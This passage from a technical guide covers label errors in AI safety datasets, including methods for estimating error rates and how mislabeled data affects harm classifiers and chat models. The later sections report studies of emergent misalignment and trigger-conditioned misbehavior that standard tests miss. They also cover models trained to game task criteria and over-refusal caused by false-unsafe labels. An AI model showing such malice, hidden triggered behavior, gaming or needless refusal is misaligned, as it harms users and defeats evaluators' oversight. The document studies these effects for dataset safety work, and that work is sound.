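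Suppose 600 texts are labeled "safe" and 400 are labeled "harmful". Of the texts labeled safe, the classifier confidently places 450 in the safe class and 50 in the harmful class. Of those labeled harmful, it confidently places 270 in the harmful class and 30 in the safe class. The remaining texts don't reach the confidence threshold for either class. Confident learning assumes they divide in the same proportions, which gives an estimated 600 × 50/500 = 60 harmful texts labeled safe and 400 × 30/300 = 40 safe texts labeled harmful. The estimated error rate is therefore 10%, and the method flags the 100 texts whose labels fit the predictions worst.

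Confident learning assumes class-dependent noise and a classifier whose confidence reliably indicates the correct label. When the classifier is wrong, the method can flag correct labels as errors. Northcutt and colleagues showed each flagged example to five crowdworkers and counted its label as wrong if fewer than three agreed with it. This check confirmed an average of only 51% of the flags across the datasets, ranging from 15% for handwritten digits to 90% for audio clips.

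Even some confirmed errors were doubtful. In IMDb, a set of film reviews labeled positive or negative, the workers did not support the original label for 725 of 1,310 flagged reviews. A majority preferred the opposite label for only 173 of those 725, and the other 552 had no majority. Judgments of harm are at least as open to dispute as judgments of whether a film review is positive.

The share of labels flagged can also be lower than the share that are wrong. A classifier trained on the dataset learns the annotators' consistent mistakes. If they marked most veiled threats safe, the classifier will predict "safe" for veiled threats, and those labels won't be flagged. Northcutt and colleagues therefore present their confirmed errors, an average of 3.3% of labels, as a lower bound.

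### Comparing labels with those of similar texts

Zhu and colleagues use a ready-made sentence encoder instead of training a classifier. The encoder turns each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings lie close together, and they then find each text's two nearest neighbors. They assume that a text and its two neighbors belong to the same true class, which lets them treat the three labels as three annotators' opinions of one text.

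With two classes, let p be the share of texts that are truly harmful. Let a be the probability that annotators mark a harmful text harmful, and b the probability that they mark a harmless text harmful. Counting gives three frequencies: the share of texts marked harmful (m₁), the share of neighboring pairs in which both are marked harmful (m₂), and the share of triples in which all three are (m₃). If errors on neighbors are independent, then

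m₁ = pa + (1 − p)b

m₂ = pa² + (1 − p)b²

m₃ = pa³ + (1 − p)b³.

The method needs triples because pairs alone would give two equations for three unknowns. In the imaginary corpus used earlier to illustrate the transition matrix, 10% of texts are harmful, and annotators mark 80% of the harmful texts and 5% of the harmless ones as harmful. This corpus would produce frequencies of 0.125, 0.066 and 0.051, and solving the equations recovers those three percentages. Swapping the names of the classes fits the frequencies equally well, so the developer must also assume that a is larger than b.

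Zhu and colleagues estimated these matrices for several safety datasets:

| Dataset | Safe texts marked unsafe | Unsafe texts marked safe | Labels changed in cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 15.4% | 11.1% | 6.96% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 12.5% | 10.7% | 4.46% |
| Anthropic red-team | 17.4% | 18.7% | 12.36% |
| Anthropic harmless, split into single items | 49.8% | 50.2% | 15.11% |
| Civil Comments, toxicity | 29.7% | 22.7% | 4.82% |
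| Civil Comments, threat | 32.9% | 18.4% | 3.95% |

The values in the last column are much lower than the error rates to their left would suggest. If half of the BeaverTails items are truly unsafe, the matrix implies that about 13% of the labels are wrong, almost twice the share that the cleaning procedure changed. Zhu and colleagues see the gap as a sign that the procedure was cautious, since it left many suspected errors alone. The matrix may instead overstate the errors.

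The method would overestimate the error rate if neighboring texts often belonged to different classes. A sentence encoder mostly captures the topic, so it may place burglary instructions next to a refusal to give them. Suppose every label is correct, the two classes are equally common, and a fifth of neighboring texts belong to opposite classes. The method would count those differences as annotation errors and report an error rate of about 11%, close to the BeaverTails figures. Mistakes shared by neighboring texts lower the estimate, because if a cluster of veiled threats is all marked safe, the labels agree and the method finds no errors.

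The Civil Comments rows are inconsistent with the dataset's share of toxic labels. If annotators marked 29.7% of harmless comments and 77.3% of toxic ones as toxic, at least 29.7% of all comments would be labeled toxic. Zhu and colleagues report about ten harmless labels for every harmful one, which puts the share at around 9%. They may have estimated the matrix on a sample with a higher share of toxic comments, but then it would not describe the whole corpus.

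### Why the split Anthropic data look like a coin toss

When both conversations in a pair belong to the same class, giving them different labels makes exactly one label wrong. Across such pairs, a conversation of either class is equally likely to get either label, so every entry in the matrix is 50%.

The split also undermines the estimator. The conversations in a pair usually differ only in the last reply, so most conversations now have a near-copy with the opposite label, which is likely to be among their nearest neighbors. Neighboring labels therefore agree less often, which can hide any information the labels still contain. They must contain some, because in some pairs one reply is a refusal and the other is harmful. But ordinary classifiers failed to detect it either. Zhu and colleagues trained two small language models, BERT and GPT-2, on the split labels, and the models' accuracy on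 held-out labels was 49.7% and 50.3%.

The 50% entries therefore do not mean that Anthropic's crowdworkers guessed.

### From a matrix to the share of wrong labels

Developers usually need to know how likely a text labeled "safe" is to be unsafe. They can calculate this with Bayes' rule from the transition matrix and the share of texts that are truly unsafe.

Suppose that share is one half in BeaverTails. Of every 1,000 items, 500 are unsafe, and annotators mark 11.1% of them, or 55.5, as safe. They correctly mark 84.6% of the 500 safe items, or 423, as safe. The share of "safe" labels that are wrong is

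55.5 / (55.5 + 423) = 11.6%.

The "unsafe" labels include 77 wrong ones (15.4% of the 500 safe items) and 444.5 correct ones (88.9% of the 500 unsafe items), so 77 / (77 + 444.5) = 14.8% of the "unsafe" labels are wrong.

If annotators with the same matrix labeled a corpus in which 10% of items were unsafe, 1.4% of the "safe" labels and 61% of the "unsafe" labels would be wrong. A developer therefore cannot apply the 11.6% and 14.8% error rates to another corpus, even if its annotators are equally careful, because those rates also depend on the share of items that are unsafe.

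### Estimating swapped pairs during preference training

Preference data need a different approach because a wrong label puts two responses in the wrong order. *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne, 2025) estimates the share of swapped pairs from a model trained on the same dataset. The method, Hölder-DPO, is a variant of direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The Hölder-DPO loss gives almost no weight to pairs whose recorded order is very unlikely under the model.

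After training, the developer calculates the probability q that the model gives to the recorded order of each pair. The estimate compares averages of q over the dataset:

estimated share of swapped pairs = 1 − mean(q) × mean(q^γ) / mean(q^(1+γ)).

Fujisawa and colleagues set γ to 2 by default. If the model gives three-quarters of the pairs a probability of 1 and the rest 0, every average is 0.75 and the estimate is 25%. If it gives all pairs the same probability, the estimate is zero.

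This works if the trained model matches the clean preferences and gives swapped pairs a probability close to zero. Pairs without a clear winner break this assumption. Suppose no pair is swapped, but the model gives half of them a probability of 0.5 because they are near-ties, and gives the rest a probability of 1. The formula then returns 17% instead of 0%.

The method can also miss swapped pairs. Fujisawa and colleagues tested it on pairs of film review continuations, where the more positive continuation was the better one, and flipped known shares of the pairs. The estimates were accurate up to a flip rate of 20% and then leveled off. At a flip rate of 40%, the estimate was 24% with the default γ, 41% with γ raised to 6, and 44% with γ raised to 8. A developer who doesn't know the true rate has no way to choose among these settings. The estimates were nearly perfect on a cleaned version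 of HH-RLHF in which GPT-4 had rewritten many of the preferred responses, but the two responses in those pairs are probably easier to tell apart than in ordinary pairs.

### Competing estimates for HH-RLHF

Published error rates for HH-RLHF range from a quarter to nearly two-fifths, but they do not count the same thing.

| Source | Estimate | Unit | What counts as an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fujisawa and colleagues | about 25% | Pair | A recorded order that the trained model finds very unlikely, inferred from the spread of its probabilities |
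| Xu and colleagues | 25% | Pair | A reward model scores the rejected response higher |
| Pan and colleagues | 39% | Probably a single response | A classifier's predictions conflict with the label |

In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model, which scores responses, on all of the dataset's original labels. In 25% of the pairs, it scored the rejected response higher than the chosen one. They flipped the labels on those pairs and used the result as the ground truth for their experiments. An AI judge rated a model trained with the flipped labels higher than one trained on the original labels, which suggests that more of the flips were right than wrong.

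The 25% disagreement rate includes both wrong labels and reward model mistakes. If the labels and the reward model were each wrong on 14.6% of pairs, independently, they would disagree on 25% of them. Perfect labels and a reward model that is wrong a quarter of the time would produce the same figure. Disagreement can also miss wrong labels, because a reward model may partly memorize the wrong labels it trained on and then agree with them. Confident learning guards against this by using only predictions on held-out data.

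The 39% comes from *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026), in which Pan, Yang and colleagues ran Cleanlab, a software package for confident learning, on five datasets. Cleanlab flagged 125,334 of the 321,600 samples in HH-RLHF. That total is exactly twice the number of training pairs, so they probably gave each response its own label. If so, much of the 39% results from converting relative labels into absolute ones. Their other results fit this explanation. Cleanlab flagged 48% of SHP, which also records which of two responses people preferred, but only 1% to 6% of each of the three datasets in which every response has its own rating.

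One of those three is PKU-SafeRLHF, where Pan and colleagues report an error rate of 1.44%. The matrix from Zhu and colleagues implies a rate of about 12% for an earlier version of the dataset if half its items are unsafe. The estimates may differ because of the labels as well as the methods, since Pan and colleagues made their labels by splitting a severity score into two ranges. Language models also helped to annotate the dataset, and a classifier can learn an annotator's consistent mistakes as easily as its correct judgments. Pan and colleagues treat the dataset as nearly clean when they use its labels as the reference in their experiments, which is risky on this evidence.

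The two 25% figures support each other less than they seem to, because both measure whether a model trained on HH-RLHF agrees with HH-RLHF. Both are therefore sensitive to near-ties and to the different instructions for the helpful and harmless parts. When Fujisawa and colleagues read the pairs their method had removed, they often found that both responses answered a harmful request, so many of these pairs may have no correct order. The estimates show that about a quarter of the pairs conflict with what a model learns from the rest. The share that annotators got wrong could be considerably smaller. It could also be larger, since the default setting of Hölder-DPO gave almost the same estimate when 40% of the film-review pairs were swapped.

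### Correcting for an imperfect judge

A language model can check every label in a corpus for much less than people would charge, but its raw count of errors is unreliable. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) shows how to correct for a language model judge's mistakes by measuring them on a small human-labeled set. The paper's goal is to certify that a model's failure rate is below some limit, but the same algebra applies when a "failure" is a wrong label.

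Let R be the true share of wrong labels. The judge flags a share t of the wrong labels and a share f of the correct ones, so overall it flags f + (t − f)R. Rearranging gives

R = (share flagged − f) / (t − f).

Suppose the judge flags 20% of a corpus. On the human-checked sample, it flags 80% of the wrong labels and 10% of the correct ones. The corrected error rate is (0.20 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10), or 14.3%.

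The correction brings its own uncertainty, because t and f come from a small sample. Feng and colleagues prove that a judge helps only if the gap between t and f is large enough, and that otherwise the human labels alone give a better answer. They also compare their method with *prediction-powered inference*, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues proposed in 2023. This takes the share that the judge flags in the whole corpus and adds the average difference between human and judge verdicts on the human-checked sample. The table shows approximate 95% margins for a true error rate of 14.3%, with 400 human-checked labels and 50,000 judged ones:

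| Judge | Human audit alone | Correction with t and f | Prediction-powered inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 80% of errors, flags 10% of correct labels | ±3.4 points | ±4.5 points | ±3.3 points |
| Catches 95% of errors, flags 2% of correct labels | ±3.4 points | ±1.7 points | ±1.6 points |

Adding 50,000 verdicts from the weaker judge barely reduces the margin of error, while adding the same number from the stronger judge halves it. In Feng and colleagues' experiments, prediction-powered inference also usually did better than their own method. They still consider t and f useful, because a developer can use the two rates to find out what is wrong with a judge.

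The human-checked sample has to come from the same corpus, because error rates measured on one kind of text do not carry over to another. A judge that handles crude insults well may do badly on disguised requests. If the developer used some human labels to choose the judge or its prompt, they need fresh labels to measure its error rates. The correction also assumes that the human labels are correct, which Feng and colleagues consider doubtful in areas where people disagree, such as safety.

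### Which estimate to trust

When a decision depends on how many labels are wrong, a random audit of a few hundred labels per class is the best choice, because it is the only method here that stays valid whatever pattern the errors follow, provided the experts label accurately. An accurate language-model judge can narrow the interval around the estimate, but the human sample is still needed to measure the judge's error rates.

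Developers who are still building a dataset can cheaply detect accidental labeling errors by having a second annotator label a random subset. They should also have an expert check some of the texts on which both annotators agreed, because comparing the two sets of labels doesn't reveal cases where both annotators made the same mistake.

Confident learning and neighbor agreement are better for comparing datasets and choosing which texts to re-read. Neighbor agreement has the stronger record of the two. Goswami and colleagues added artificial errors to 16 datasets and scored each method out of 100 for how well it found them. On hate-speech tweets, neighbor agreement scored between 70 and 78, depending on the type of error, and confident learning scored between 52 and 62. Their benchmark did not test estimates of the overall error rate, and a method can rank suspicious labels well while misjudging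 how many are wrong.

A developer can test any automatic estimate by flipping extra labels at random. If the original estimate is ε and the developer flips a share f of the labels, the new estimate should be ε + f(1 − 2ε). For example, an estimate of 10% should rise to 26% after the developer flips 20% of the labels. If the estimate barely moves, the method has reached the highest error rate it can report, as Hölder-DPO did on the film reviews. Passing the test is less informative than failing it, because random flips are easier to detect than the errors people make when labeling veiled threats.

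The most useful check for preference pairs is a human audit that lets reviewers answer "no real difference". Developers may want to reverse swapped pairs and drop ties, but a model's disagreement with the recorded order does not distinguish the two.

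## Supervised fine-tuning on mislabeled safety data

A wrong label affects a harm classifier, which learns to predict labels, differently from a chat model, which learns to imitate example responses. When a classifier is trained on a wrong label, correct labels on similar texts counteract it. But a harmful response mislabeled as safe becomes one of the examples a chat model learns to imitate, and no example teaches the model to avoid that response.

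### Random errors in a harm classifier

A harm classifier outputs the probability that a text is harmful. It is usually trained to minimize *cross-entropy*, the average of −log of the probability it assigns to each observed label. This trains it to output the share of similar texts marked harmful. If a share p of them is truly harmful and annotators flip labels at rate ε, it outputs ε + (1 − 2ε)p. At a flip rate of 0.2, that is 0.8 for clearly harmful texts and 0.2 for clearly harmless ones. A cutoff of 0.5 still gives the right decisions, but blocking only texts that score above 0.9 would block nothing.

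This no longer holds once a large network memorizes every training label, including the wrong ones. Its training loss then keeps falling while its accuracy on new texts gets worse.

Models tend to memorize wrong labels late in training. Zhu, Hedderich and colleagues (2022), in *Is BERT Robust to Label Noise?*, fine-tuned BERT to sort news articles into four topics after changing some of the labels at random. With 70% of the labels wrong, accuracy on correctly labeled test articles fell by only about 10%. BERT could tolerate so many errors partly because they were spread over three topics, about 23% each, so the right label was still the most common at 30%. If there are only two labels, such as harmful and harmless, they carry no information when half of them are flipped at random.

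When training continued, BERT memorized the wrong labels and its accuracy dropped sharply. Developers can avoid this with *early stopping*, which means measuring accuracy on held-out texts during training and keeping the version that scored best. Zhu, Hedderich and colleagues found that noisy held-out labels were often good enough for choosing that version, as expected when uniform label flips leave the ranking of classifiers unchanged. They also tried four methods designed to handle label noise, and even the best gained less than 4% over early stopping alone.

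Errors that followed a pattern lowered accuracy much more than random errors did. The training labels for news in Hausa, a West African language, came from word lists. One rule assigned the topic "Africa" to texts that named an African country or capital. About half of the word-list labels were wrong, and accuracy was up to 35% lower than with correct labels. BERT had learned the errors along with the correct labels, because the same words predicted both. Training loss could be used to find random errors, because it was clearly higher on the mislabeled texts when training stopped, but it separated word-list errors from correct labels far less well. Harm labels based on keywords have the same weakness.

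### Label noise in larger models

*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) repeats the random-flip experiment with three newer models: GPT-2 (124 million parameters), Qwen2 (500 million) and Llama-2 (7 billion). Each model learned from 10,000 reviews to write whether a review was positive or negative. The table shows accuracy on 1,000 correctly labeled test reviews.

| Labels flipped | GPT-2 | Qwen2 | Llama-2 |
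|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.3% | 94.4% | 94.1% |
| 20% | 90.7% | 90.7% | 91.6% |
| 30% | 88.8% | 81.6% | 95.1% |
| 40% | 75.5% | 57.7% | 85.1% |

The formula for uniform flips implies that 10,000 labels with a 40% flip rate carry about as much information as 400 clean ones for a method that averages. That can be enough for an easy task, but the result becomes unreliable. Three more Llama-2 runs at 40%, differing only in random seed, reached 95.7%, 83.5% and 27.2% accuracy. The last figure is below chance, which is possible because the model writes its answer as text and anything other than the right word counts as a mistake.

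GPT-2's 75.5% accuracy may come from flipping labels selected for their influence on the model, rather than labels chosen at random. It matches the figure an appendix gives for selected flips, while random flips lowered accuracy only to 82.3%. If the 75.5% does come from selected flips, they lowered accuracy by about seven points more than random flips at the same rate.

*Low-rank adaptation* (LoRA) did no better than full fine-tuning in GPT-2 at 40% label noise, with an accuracy of 73.9%. LoRA trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. Earlier work cited in the paper had found that such methods resist label noise better.

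The paper also compares models trained on clean labels with models trained on noisy ones, layer by layer. It measures the accuracy of a linear probe on each layer and the similarity between the models' layers, using *centered kernel alignment* (CKA). CKA is 1 when two models arrange the same texts in the same pattern, even if one pattern is rotated. The early layers stayed similar, while the later layers, which contain most of the information about the task, changed most. Attention patterns, which control how the model combines information from different words, changed little.

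The changes in the later layers were much larger than ordinary variation between runs. Models trained on clean labels with different seeds had CKA values of at least 0.89, compared with 0.11 to 0.42 for models trained on noisy labels. Activations changed even when the model's answer stayed the same. In Qwen2 at 40% noise, the last layer's CKA was 0.26 for reviews whose predicted label changed and 0.61 for the rest. Accuracy therefore understates how much label noise changes a model. This could matter to a developer who later reads or edits those layers, but these results all come from reviews, questions and translations, not harm data.

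### Errors between easily confused classes

Some mistakes are more natural than others. Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, tested this on Laya, a classifier with about 395 million parameters that answers questions such as which department should handle a customer's message. They compared random wrong labels with *confusable* ones, which replace the right answer with the wrong answer that models trained on clean labels found most plausible. Since they also trained Laya on smaller clean datasets, the cost of the errors can be expressed as lost data:

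| Wrong labels among 2,818 examples | Accuracy | Clean examples with similar accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.9% | 2,818 |
| 10%, random | about 86.7% | about 2,100 or more |
| 20%, random | about 83.5% | 1,000 to 1,400 |
| 20%, confusable | about 79.5% | about 560 |
| 40%, random | about 78.2% | 300 to 560 |

A 20% rate of confusable errors did nearly as much damage as a 40% rate of random errors. Confusable errors all push the boundary between two classes in the same direction, while random errors push it in several. Each noisy result comes from a single run, so small differences mean little. Khan and Misri also used the test texts to decide which answers were confusable, which may exaggerate the gap between the two error types. In every noisy run, the model's average confidence was lower than its accuracy, as expected from the cross-entropy calculation.

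When annotators mistake veiled threats for jokes, a harm classifier is trained on wrong labels for easily confused examples. A linear probe trained on the same labels has fewer adjustable weights to memorize them with, but it can still learn a mistake that annotators make consistently.

### How a chat model reproduces harmful examples

A chat model learns a distribution over whole responses. Let q(y | x) be the distribution of example responses y to prompts of type x. If a share λ of them is harmful, then

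q(y | x) = (1 − λ)·g(y | x) + λ·b(y | x),

where g is the distribution of good responses and b is the distribution of harmful ones. Fine-tuning searches for the model p that minimizes the average of −log p(y | x) over the examples. This average equals

H(q) + KL(q ‖ p).

H(q) is the entropy of the data, which training cannot change. KL(q ‖ p) measures how far the model is from the data, and it is zero only when p = q. The best-fitting model therefore gives harmful responses a total probability of λ. Adding more data with the same share of harmful examples brings this probability closer to λ rather than zero.

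A classifier with a cutoff of 0.5 can still be right every time when 20% of its training labels are flipped. But if 20% of the example responses to a given type of prompt are harmful, a chat model that samples from its learned distribution gives a harmful response to that type of prompt one time in five.

The error rate that matters is the share of mislabeled examples among responses to a particular type of prompt. For example, a dataset might contain 10,000 examples, including 500 responses to harmful requests, of which 100 refuse and 400 comply. If annotators recognize 80% of the harmful responses and the developer removes them, the 80 they missed make up only 0.8% of the remaining dataset but 44% of the remaining responses to harmful requests.

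*Greedy decoding*, in which the model always outputs the most probable next token, can hide the effect of a minority of bad examples. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* reports that replacing 40% of the French translations in the fine-tuning data with unrelated French sentences lowered Llama-2's translation score only from 52.0 to 50.4. The unrelated sentences had little in common, so no single wrong continuation was likely to be more probable than the correct one. Harmful responses, however, share features such as a willingness to help with crimes, which a model can learn and apply to new prompts.

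### Fine-tuning on labeled harmful responses

Choi, Du and Li (2024), in *Safety-Aware Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, fine-tuned the chat version of Llama-2 on 3,000 question-and-answer pairs from BeaverTails, of which between 10% and 30% were labeled harmful. With 10% harmful examples, a moderation model classified 35.2% of the replies to test questions as harmful, and with 30% it classified 40.9% as harmful. Measures of helpfulness hardly changed, so a developer who tracked only helpfulness would not have noticed the harmful replies.

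The share of harmful replies did not match the share of harmful examples in the data. It was already far above 10% when 10% of the examples were harmful, and it rose by less than 6 points when that share rose to 30%. Labeling errors may be part of the reason, because when Choi and colleagues removed every example labeled harmful from the 30% mixture, 32.0% of the replies were still harmful.

Some of the examples labeled safe were probably harmful. The estimated transition matrix for BeaverTails implied that 11.6% of "safe" labels would be wrong in a balanced corpus. At that rate, about 240 of the 2,100 remaining examples were harmful. Fine-tuning on harmless examples can also weaken a model's refusals, and the moderation model makes mistakes too. The experiment cannot separate these causes, but it shows that removing every example labeled harmful is not enough to make a model safe.

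### Harm that spreads to unrelated topics

Generalization can help a model ignore scattered errors, but it does harm when the model learns a broad trait from a narrow set of examples. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws, and the model began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. They called this *emergent misalignment*.

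In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) produced the same effect with bad advice about health, law, cars and other subjects. To find out how much bad data it takes, they fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of good and bad examples, each totaling 6,000. They then asked 44 unrelated questions and counted answers that showed malice or promoted illegal or unethical acts. Misalignment appeared when 25% of the health answers were subtly wrong, but with code it appeared only when 75% of the examples were flawed.

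Wang and colleagues used a *sparse autoencoder*, which breaks a model's activations into a large number of separate features, many of which a person can interpret. One feature responded to the speech of morally questionable characters, so they called it the "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made misaligned models behave better. The feature became noticeably more active when just 5% of the examples were bad, far below the share at which the misalignment score rose above zero.

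Wang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o learned many characters during pre-training, including malicious ones. Making a malicious character more likely is an efficient way to lower the loss because it raises the probability of every bad answer in the fine-tuning data at once. But the same character also behaves badly on other topics. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones, which is a problem for labeling because annotators are more likely to miss subtle errors.

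### Disagreement about small amounts of bad data

Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, ran similar mixtures on GPT-4o with 10% to 90% correct examples of code and of financial, health and legal advice. Two of the three authors work at Invisible Technologies, a data company that has a commercial interest in demand for clean data. The paper contradicts itself about what happens when 10% to 25% of the data are wrong:

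| Part of the paper | Quality of answers in the trained domain | Moral alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract | Drops dramatically | Not affected |
| Results | No significant effect | No significant effect |
| Discussion | Drops steeply | Misaligned outputs rise tenfold |

The conclusion also warns of a dramatic loss of both quality and safety when 10% of the data are wrong. But according to the caption of the moral alignment graph, noticeable effects first appear above 75% incorrect data, and there is no effect at all for code. The results and the caption are probably closer to the measurements than the warnings are.

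The experiment also has no control model fine-tuned on 100% correct data. Ouyang and colleagues use the original GPT-4o, with no fine-tuning, in its place. If a model trained on 90% correct data does worse than the original, the cause could be the incorrect 10% or the fine-tuning itself. The paper therefore cannot support a limit of 10% incorrect data.

### What the good examples do

The number of bad examples in a training set predicts little unless we also know what other data they are mixed with. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OLMo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 5,900 examples of bad career advice. Afterward, about 45% of the model's answers to general questions were misaligned. Training on a random 5% of the examples, about 295, gave a similar or slightly higher rate, while training on 1% had little effect.

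In the OpenAI mixtures, 300 bad examples among 5,700 good ones produced no measurable misalignment. The comparison is rough because the models, subjects and graders differ, but it suggests that good examples limit the spread of harm, even though none of them cancels a particular bad response. They make a careful style of answering more likely, which counteracts the reckless style that bad examples encourage.

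If so, replacing a bad response with a good one should work better than deleting it. Epifano (2026) tested this in *Correct, Don't Delete* with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and a mixture of bad medical advice and ordinary chat, either deleting a quarter of the bad examples or replacing their answers with corrected ones. Replacement reduced emergent misalignment more than deletion did. In a separate test on a model already trained on the bad advice, corrected answers to other medical questions worked about as well as corrected answers to the original questions.

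The number of wrong labels in a dataset is a poor guide to the harm they will do, and removing some of them may achieve little when many remain. Paulo and colleagues removed a random 20% of the bad career advice and saw almost no change. Removing the 20% that they estimated to be most influential lowered the misalignment rate from 45% to about 40%. Removing the least influential 20% raised it to almost 55%, even though every example removed was bad advice.

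### Dilution can hide the damage

Mixing good examples with bad ones can also teach a model to behave badly only in certain contexts. Suppose a fifth of the examples are reckless and the rest are careful. If nothing in the prompts predicts the style, a model minimizes its loss by giving the reckless style a probability of 0.2 on every prompt. Uncertainty about style then adds an average of 0.72 bits per example to the loss. If all the reckless examples and none of the careful ones are about fish, a model that is reckless only about fish avoids this added loss. Training therefore favors the conditional behavior whenever the bad examples share a recognizable feature.

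In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on recipe datasets in which every fish recipe contained a poisonous ingredient and every other recipe was safe. The poisoned fish recipes made up 10%, 20% or 30% of each dataset. They then asked the models general questions, with and without a reference to the sea. None of the models gave misaligned answers to the questions without one. GPT-4o trained on the 20% dataset gave misaligned answers 4.3% of the time when a question about making quick money mentioned the maritime industry, and 8.7% of the time when a user was bored on a fishing trip.

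The format a model is told to answer in can trigger misaligned answers. After fine-tuning on a mixture of ordinary chat and 20% insecure code, GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers to standard questions. When Dubiński and colleagues told it to write its answers inside a code template, 22.3% were misaligned.

Further training on good data can hide the problem in the same way. Wang and colleagues found that models no longer showed emergent misalignment in their tests after training on a few hundred good examples. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of good chat, and the models still gave misaligned answers to prompts with code-related cues. Good results on standard questions are therefore weak evidence that good data have repaired a model.

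### Dilution can strengthen the damage

In the fish experiment, the safe recipes limited where the harm appeared. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found cases where bad examples had little effect until they were mixed with clean ones.

The simplest case involves mislabeled images. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned a small network that could already recognize handwritten digits on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4, each with a white patch in one corner and the wrong label "7". The training data also included correctly labeled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 without the patch. When they put the patch on new images of 5, 6, 8 and 9, the network labeled 9.8% of them as 7. When they added 9,000 correctly labeled images of 0 to 4 without the patch to the training data, that figure rose to 60.5%.

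The extra images changed the easiest way to fit the data. Without them, every 0 to 4 in the fine-tuning set had the label "7", so a digit's shape was enough to predict it. With the clean images added, shape alone no longer predicted a 7, which left the patch as the explanation. Adding the same number of correctly labeled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 instead lowered the figure to 6.2%, so the effect depends on clean examples that resemble the mislabeled ones.

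Clarke and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on examples in which the assistant games the stated criterion for a task, under a system prompt that asks for this. Such prompts are meant to stop the bad behavior from spreading to other situations. The share of misaligned answers under that prompt rose from 4.3% to 6.7% after training on these examples alone. When the examples made up only 20% of the training set and the rest were good answers to similar tasks under a normal prompt, the share was 15.7%. Under the normal prompt, it stayed at about 4.5%.

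Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression model. Let n_p be the number of bad examples and n_c the number of clean ones, and let q measure how closely the clean tasks resemble the bad ones, from 0 to 1. The *trigger* is the feature that only the bad examples have. On new prompts that contain the trigger, the model shows a fraction L of the bad behavior:

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c)).

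The constants a and c describe how strongly training resists linking the behavior to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With a = 50 and c = 1,500, values the paper chose for illustration, 5,000 bad examples alone give L = 3%. Adding 100,000 closely matched clean examples raises L to 76%. Adding unrelated clean examples (q = 0) leaves L at 3%, however many there are.

This model fits the general shape of the results, but it does not explain why a large number of bad examples sometimes teach the behavior on their own. The language-model experiments also used small models and bad data designed to contain a trigger. When the researchers removed the trigger in one experiment, the effect disappeared.

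Random labeling errors have no trigger, so dilution should not strengthen them in this way, but systematic errors might have one. If annotators routinely miss harmful instructions written as fiction, and the correctly labeled examples are ordinary questions, the fictional style could become the trigger. A distinctive template could also become the trigger when a developer merges a badly labeled dataset with a clean one. In either case, the suspect examples could look harmless when tested on their own.

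### How well deliberate errors represent annotation errors

Most of these experiments used deliberately wrong data. Typically, a language model wrote thousands of bad answers under the same instruction, so the answers resembled one another more than people's honest mistakes do.

Wang and colleagues tested whether naturally bad data have the same effect. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on vulnerable functions from real software, on poor human answers to math questions, and on human questions and answers that were broken or violated content rules. Some of the models gave answers that counted as misaligned, but these models were also partly incoherent. With the incoherent models excluded, less than 1% of answers were misaligned for every dataset. Models trained on the bad datasets scored only slightly worse than models trained on matching good ones, and the toxic persona feature was barely active.

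According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), reported rates of emergent misalignment depend on the grader and on the cutoff for calling an answer misaligned, and misalignment can be hard to distinguish from a general loss of ability. Rates from different papers are therefore not directly comparable.

The human datasets are a good stand-in for honest mistakes in factual or technical answers, but a worse one for false-safe labels in a harm corpus. A flawed proof gives no sign of bad intent, while burglary instructions that an annotator missed are as harmful as those an attacker inserted. Wang and colleagues also say that their results do not rule out emergent misalignment from more clearly malicious human data.

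The BeaverTails experiment comes closer to real mislabeling because its harmful responses came from a real safety dataset. But annotators had recognized those responses as harmful, whereas real false-safe examples are the ones they missed, which are probably milder or better disguised. A more direct test would have experts find the false-safe examples in a corpus and compare models trained with and without them. Until such a test is done, results with deliberately wrong data are best read as a warning about consistent, clearly harmful errors. They probably overstate the danger of scattered factual mistakes.

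### False-unsafe labels and over-refusal

False-unsafe labels can cause *over-refusal*, the refusal of harmless requests. The amount of over-refusal depends on what the developer does with the examples marked unsafe.

A hypothetical safety dataset contains 1,000 questions that mention weapons. Of these, 300 are harmful and are paired with refusals. The other 700 are harmless, such as how museums preserve old swords, and are paired with helpful answers. Annotators wrongly mark 280 of the harmless questions (40%) as unsafe.

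| What the developer does with the 280 examples | Refusals | Helpful answers | Share refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps them, as correct labels would require | 300 | 700 | 30% |
| Deletes them | 300 | 420 | 42% |
| Replaces each answer with a refusal | 580 | 420 | 58% |

Even deletion makes refusals more common among questions about weapons. It also removes the examples from which the model learns to tell a dangerous request from a harmless one on the same subject. If too few remain, the word "weapon" becomes a good predictor of refusal.

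Greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next word, tends to hide scattered errors but can make over-refusal worse. Refusals often begin with the same few words, while helpful answers begin in many different ways. Suppose 30% of the training responses to some type of harmless question are refusals with the same first word, and the most common first word among the helpful answers starts only 20% of all responses. With greedy decoding, the model would then start with the refusal word every time and refuse every question of that type, even though 70% of its examples were helpful.

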